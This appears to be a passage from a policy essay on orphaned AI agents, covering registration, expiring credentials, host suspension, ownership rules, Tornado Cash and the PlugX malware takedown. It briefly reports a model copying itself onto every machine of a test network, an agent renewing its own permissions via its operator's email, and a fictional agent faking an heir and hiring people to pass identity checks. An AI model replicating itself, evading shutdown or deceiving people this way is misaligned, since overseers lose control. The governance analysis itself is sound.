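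Poor records also make it harder to plug the wells that states do know about. In one study cited in the National Academies' *The Orphan Well Problem* (2026), records gave the depth of only 49% of orphan wells and the date of last production for 16%. A contractor who doesn't know how deep a well is can't tell what size rig to bring. Many older wells have no marker and lie under soil, plants or buildings. Magnetometers can find a buried well by its steel casing, but people in Appalachia pulled casings out for scrap during the world wars. Methane sensors miss wells that don't leak.

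*Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, the part of the US Code that governs the federal clean-up grants, lets states spend some of the money on searching for wells. According to USGS's *Plugging the Gaps*, data on known wells will help agencies decide where the money should go. An unrecorded well can't be considered for funding, even if it leaks badly.

Unlike a well, an orphaned agent can move, which makes it harder to find. But it has to keep contacting other computers, and each contact can leave a record. The shopkeeper's server logs would show the internet address that sent the flood of requests, and she could usually find the host's name through a public lookup, but she would not learn from either whose agent it was.

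### Registration

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that governments require AI agents to register, as companies do. A company must file an address and name someone to accept legal papers, so a person who wants to sue it doesn't have to track down its shareholders. An agent's entry would similarly name a person or business responsible for it. Private registries could do this for their own members, but Hadfield argues that only a public one could help people who aren't members.

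Like Leibo and colleagues, Hadfield wants it to be possible to stop an agent from doing business by revoking its registration. She would legally require anyone who does business with an agent to check its registration, much as US employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work. A regulator could then act against an agent without knowing where it runs.

*Law at the Speed of AI* adds that an agent should be registered when its operator launches it, because a later entry wouldn't show who authorized what the agent had already done. Each copy would get its own entry, linked to the original. The paper proposes doing this with protocols from Nooriam, a company that would benefit if governments adopted them. It also summarizes law professor Kevin Werbach's scheme, which has three levels of registration. The lowest gives an agent only an identifier. The next records who deployed it and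 what it may do, in return for some legal protection, and the highest also requires a surety bond.

The European Union already requires high-risk AI systems to be registered, but this wouldn't have helped the shopkeeper. The register lists the system and its provider, and most agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

A registered person or company can still disappear, and an entry that names a dissolved company is of little use. Requiring yearly renewal would at least reveal the problem, since a dissolved company won't renew. The entry could also name a second person who has agreed to switch the agent off and has the means to do it.

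A larger gap is that some agents never have to present a registration. The price-checking agent only loads web pages that the shop shows to everyone. The shop could turn away unregistered agents, but an agent can pose as an ordinary browser.

Some agents won't depend on paying customers or hosts. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes an October 2026 experiment by Anthropic using an openly available model. In four of five trials, the model copied itself to all eight machines in a network. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result is little evidence of what would happen on well-defended networks. But a copy running on a hijacked computer needs no hosting account, and a register would only limit what it could buy or earn elsewhere.

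A register might also protect owners who have lost control of an agent. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English court made a man pay for goods his wife had ordered on credit after he became insane. He was liable because he had earlier let the trader believe she could act for him, and nobody had told the trader otherwise. An owner who loses the keys to an agent could face similar claims from the agent's suppliers. A public notice that the agent no longer had authority might prevent these claims, though a legislature would probably have to make such a notice binding on people who never read it.

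### Permissions that expire

If a credential has an expiry date, an agent whose operator disappears loses access unless somebody acts. If a permission lasts $T$ days and the operator disappears at a random point in that period, the agent keeps it for $T/2$ days on average and $T$ days at most. Shorter periods cut this time but create more work, as the marketing company with 200 agents would find:

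| Renewal period | Average time an abandoned agent keeps its permission | Renewals a year for 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | About 10,400 |
| 30 days | 15 days | About 2,400 |
| 90 days | 45 days | About 800 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 200 |

Someone would have to approve about 40 renewals every working day if they were weekly, and would soon stop checking them. Short renewal periods make more sense for agents that can spend money or read private data, and long ones for the rest.

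A person also has to do the renewing. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues security certificates to websites, chose a 90-day lifetime for its certificates partly to encourage site owners to automate renewal. Automation suits certificates, but it also lets a website nobody has looked at for years keep a valid one. An agent with access to its operator's email could likewise click its own renewal link. A confirmation from the operator's phone would be better evidence that somebody is still there.

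Expiry also limits how long an agent can keep using a revoked permission. Under the design in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a business that hasn't heard about a revocation will still reject the credential once it expires. Any helper agents lose their permissions too, because theirs derive from the main agent's.

If agents must be renewed to keep running, some useful ones will stop because the person who renews them is on holiday. An agent that orders medicine for a clinic shouldn't shut down without warning. It could lose permission to make new kinds of purchases on the day of a missed renewal and stop completely two weeks later, after the host has tried to reach a second contact.

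### What must operators do when they retire an agent?

Neither US nor EU law seems to contain a general duty to shut down AI agents before their operator closes. The closest US guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which recommends that organizations have a process for decommissioning AI systems safely but doesn't specify what the process should include.

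NIST's security controls for federal agencies are more specific. They require agencies to disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to a user or have been inactive for a period the agency sets. The controls cover accounts that programs use, so a diligent agency would catch many forgotten agents. A private company has to follow them only if a contract or another law requires it. An inactivity limit also wouldn't catch an unmonitored agent that is still running.

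Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that learns its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and a deployer must stop using a high-risk system that it has reason to think presents a risk. Those duties won't apply before December 2027, and they depend on the provider or deployer still being there to carry them out.

A legislature could instead require directors to list the company's agents, revoke their credentials and certify both steps before the company dissolves. This would help with orderly closures, but many small companies never file for dissolution. They stop answering their mail, and the state eventually removes them from the register.

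### What could a host do?

When nobody renews an agent's permissions or answers letters about it, its host can often still stop it. Hosts already take complaints about some kinds of harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to let people report illegal content electronically and to decide on the reports promptly, though a flood of requests from an agent may not count as content. US copyright law gives hosts a reason to remove material after a complaint, because those that follow the law's procedure avoid liability.

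A similar procedure for agents could start with a notice that gives the agent's internet address, the time and an extract from the victim's logs. The host would forward it to the customer with a deadline and suspend the agent if nobody replied. A seven-day deadline would be useless to the shopkeeper, who loses about $5,700 a day, because her week of losses would already be over. But a very short deadline would let a company shut down a competitor's agent with a false complaint.

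The host could avoid much of this problem by first blocking only the agent's traffic to her shop. That would end the harm within minutes and do little damage to an innocent operator. The host could then take a few days to find out whether anyone still runs the agent before suspending it completely.

Suspension should also preserve the evidence. A host that deletes an unpaid account may destroy the only record of what the agent did. Under the US Stored Communications Act, a government agency can require a provider to keep records for 90 days and can renew the request for another 90, but the shopkeeper can't make that request. A law could require hosts to keep a copy of any suspended agent's disk for 90 days. If storage costs five cents a gigabyte per month, keeping a 100-gigabyte copy that long would cost $15. The copy might contain other people's private data, so the host should release it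 only under a court order.

Hosts would want protection in return. A host that suspends the wrong customer may face a claim for breach of contract, and suspending a bankrupt customer may violate the automatic stay. A law protecting hosts that follow the procedure would remove one reason to leave an agent running. It wouldn't apply to agents on home computers or on a blockchain.

### Who owns an abandoned agent?

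Most victims of an abandoned agent only need it switched off. But the agent may also have money in its wallet or do work that somebody values. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that ordinary property law can determine who may take over such an agent. Fagan is concerned about taxes as well as harm. An ownerless program that prepares tax returns could undercut competitors, because nobody would pay tax on its income.

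If someone can trace the agent to its creator, Fagan would make the creator the owner, following the rule that whoever owns a cow owns its calf. This would apply even to an agent that another agent created without being told to. Fagan reasons that a company would invest less in its agents if it could lose what they produce. The company also couldn't escape liability by pointing out that it never asked for the second agent.

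An agent may be untraceable because its owner lost it, because another agent created it without identifying information, or because its owner deliberately hid the connection. If an untraceable agent sits on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would give it to that firm. If it is on a public cloud, he would give it to the first person who gains decrypted access, just as a hunter owns a wild animal once he catches it. Fagan would apply the same rule to an agent that can't be traced because the company behind it has dissolved.

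Fagan sees no advantage in making the government the default owner, because the government would own an agent it didn't control, and nobody else would have a reason to pursue it. He also argues that Amazon, for example, has no more reason than anyone else to improve an agent on its servers. That is a fair argument against giving Amazon the agent, but Amazon can still turn off the server.

Few people would compete to capture the price-checking agent, because it has no money and brings only trouble. For agents like this, Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty to whoever first takes custody of one or eliminates it.

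His account probably overstates how many agents have no owner. A bankruptcy trustee may still have authority over a failed company's agent, and in England the property of a dissolved company passes to the Crown. The first person to take control of such an agent could be taking it from creditors or the state.

### Would the rule reward thieves?

Suppose somebody steals the key to the Spore.fun agent's wallet, which held $114,072, and deletes the records that connect the agent to its developers. A simple finders-keepers rule would make the thief the owner, because the thief would be the first to have access to the agent after it became untraceable.

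Fagan discusses two protections in existing law. Courts usually refuse to reward a finder who trespassed. In *Favorite v. Miller* (1978), a man with a metal detector dug up part of a statue of King George III on someone else's land in Connecticut, and the court gave the fragment to the landowner. US computer-crime law also prohibits breaking into a cloud account. Fagan notes that a legislature could change that law to permit the capture of untraceable AI.

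That change would be risky, because an outsider often can't tell whether an agent has an owner until after breaking in. People who wanted to rob agents could say, sometimes truthfully, that they had thought the agents were abandoned.

The law of salvage at sea offers a safer model. Someone who rescues a ship gets a reward, but the owner keeps the ship. Someone who found an abandoned agent could report it to a registrar, who would ask the host to freeze it and would publish a notice. If no owner came forward within 90 days, a court could appoint somebody to run the agent or shut it down, pay its victims from its wallet and give the finder a share. A 10% share of the Spore.fun wallet would be $11,407. This wouldn't deter a thief who expected to get away with all $114,072, but it would give honest people a reason to report an agent, which they could do without breaking into it.

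Bounties for harmful agents have a different weakness, because anyone can launch more agents to collect them. In 1902, the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and people began raising rats. If a bounty were $500 and launching a harmful agent cost $20, a dishonest hunter could make $480 by launching an agent and then catching it. The payer should therefore investigate where an agent came from before paying. This takes time and money, but it could also identify an owner who ought to cover the cost.

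### Software that nobody can control

Fagan's rule gives ownership to whoever takes control, so it doesn't help when nobody can take control. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned software like this: Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million, and six users sued.

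In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers permanently gave up the power to change its main contracts. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit later ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction those contracts. The sanctions law covers property in which a foreign person or group has an interest, and the court held that the contracts weren't property because no one could stop others from using them, so no one could own them. It left any change in the law to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

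The ruling interprets one sanctions law and doesn't cover contracts that somebody can still change. Most AI agents also depend on things that people control. Hu and Fangting expect authorities to quarantine agents they can't shut down, by getting websites to delist them and companies to freeze their digital dollars. The Tornado Cash sanctions led to an early example of such a freeze in August 2022, when Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC, the digital dollar it issues, at the sanctioned addresses.

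Courts can also hold people responsible for software that has no owner. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on the two more serious charges.

### An heir for every agent

Hu and Fangting's fictional standard, which they published in August 2026, tries to prevent agents from becoming ownerless in the first place. Every agent on the blockchain would have to name a human owner, or a community that governs it, and an heir. When the owner dies, it would work as follows:

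1. A registry on the blockchain records the death.
2. The heir has a limited time to claim the agent.
3. If the heir doesn't claim it, a community of verified humans votes on a new steward.
4. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a commons that the community governs together.

Hu and Fangting then tested their own design against attacks, using AI models to help play both sides. An attacker could bribe the people who certify deaths and take over the agents of someone who is still alive. Someone who already has a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep collecting the agent's earnings. Most seriously, a contract that transfers a valuable agent when a particular person dies gives others a reason to kill that person.

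They respond by requiring several independent certifiers, each with money at stake, and a waiting period in which the owner can prove that they are alive. These measures work in the story, but they recreate the notaries and courts that blockchains were meant to make unnecessary. In the last attack, the agent inherits itself by inventing an heir, buying identity credentials, and hiring people to pass the biometric checks. Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest has no end, because faking a verified identity becomes more profitable as its value rises.

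This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how likely these attacks would be. But the reasoning also applies to Fagan's proposal, because any rule that transfers a valuable agent when its owner disappears will reward people who can make the owner disappear or appear to have disappeared.

Freezing an ownerless agent instead of handing it to a claimant would remove much of the reward for falsely reporting its operator dead. If a registry wrongly declared an operator dead, the agent would stop until the operator proved otherwise, but nobody else would have gained its wallet. An heir could then claim the agent through an ordinary court. On a blockchain, however, the operator would have to build in the freeze before launch, because nobody may be able to add it later.

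### How France and the United States removed PlugX

Governments have already removed abandoned software from thousands of computers. One example is PlugX, malware that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. In about 2020, hackers whom the US Justice Department links to the Chinese government released a version that spreads through USB drives. They later abandoned the server that sent it commands, but the infected computers kept contacting the server's internet address.

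In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to get control of an internet address that computers infected with the PlugX malware were contacting. Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted it every day, and about 2.5 million did over six months. Sekoia found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. It could have sent the command to all the infected computers, but they belonged to other people in more than 170 countries, and running a command on them without permission could have been a crime. Sekoia offered to help national authorities do it instead.

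| | Legal authority | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sekoia, from September 2023 | Control of the server's address, but no right to change other people's computers | It recorded which addresses made contact |
| France, from July 2024 | A criminal investigation by the Paris prosecutor | Police and Sekoia began removing PlugX from about 3,000 infected computers |
| United States, August 2024 to January 2025 | Nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania | The FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers |

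By the end of 2024, Sekoia had sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses in participating countries, about 6% of the number that had been contacting the server each day. The self-delete command left PlugX on infected USB drives, which could reinfect the same computers. Sekoia had worked out a way to clean drives that were plugged in, but it risked damaging people's files.

Sekoia took control of the abandoned malware for $7, not counting staff time, but the first official removals came ten months later. A finders-keepers rule might have given Sekoia a claim to the malware, but not to the computers it had infected. The delay was also dangerous in principle, because any criminal who had got the address first could have used it to send their own commands.

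AI agents may be harder to remove in this way, because an agent has a remote off-switch only if somebody built one. Every copy of this PlugX variant contacted the same address and could be deleted with the same command. If an agent runs on a rented server, the host can turn off the machine without sending the agent a command. Remote removal would be more useful for agents on other people's computers, such as the copies of OpenClaw that the Cline attack installed on thousands of machines.

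However, the warrants might not be available for an ordinary orphaned agent. A US federal rule lets one judge authorize remote searches of computers in many districts if hackers have damaged them. When an operator installs an agent on their own computer and then dies, nobody has hacked that computer. The police might therefore need a new law before they could stop the agent remotely, even if they knew exactly where it was and how to stop it.
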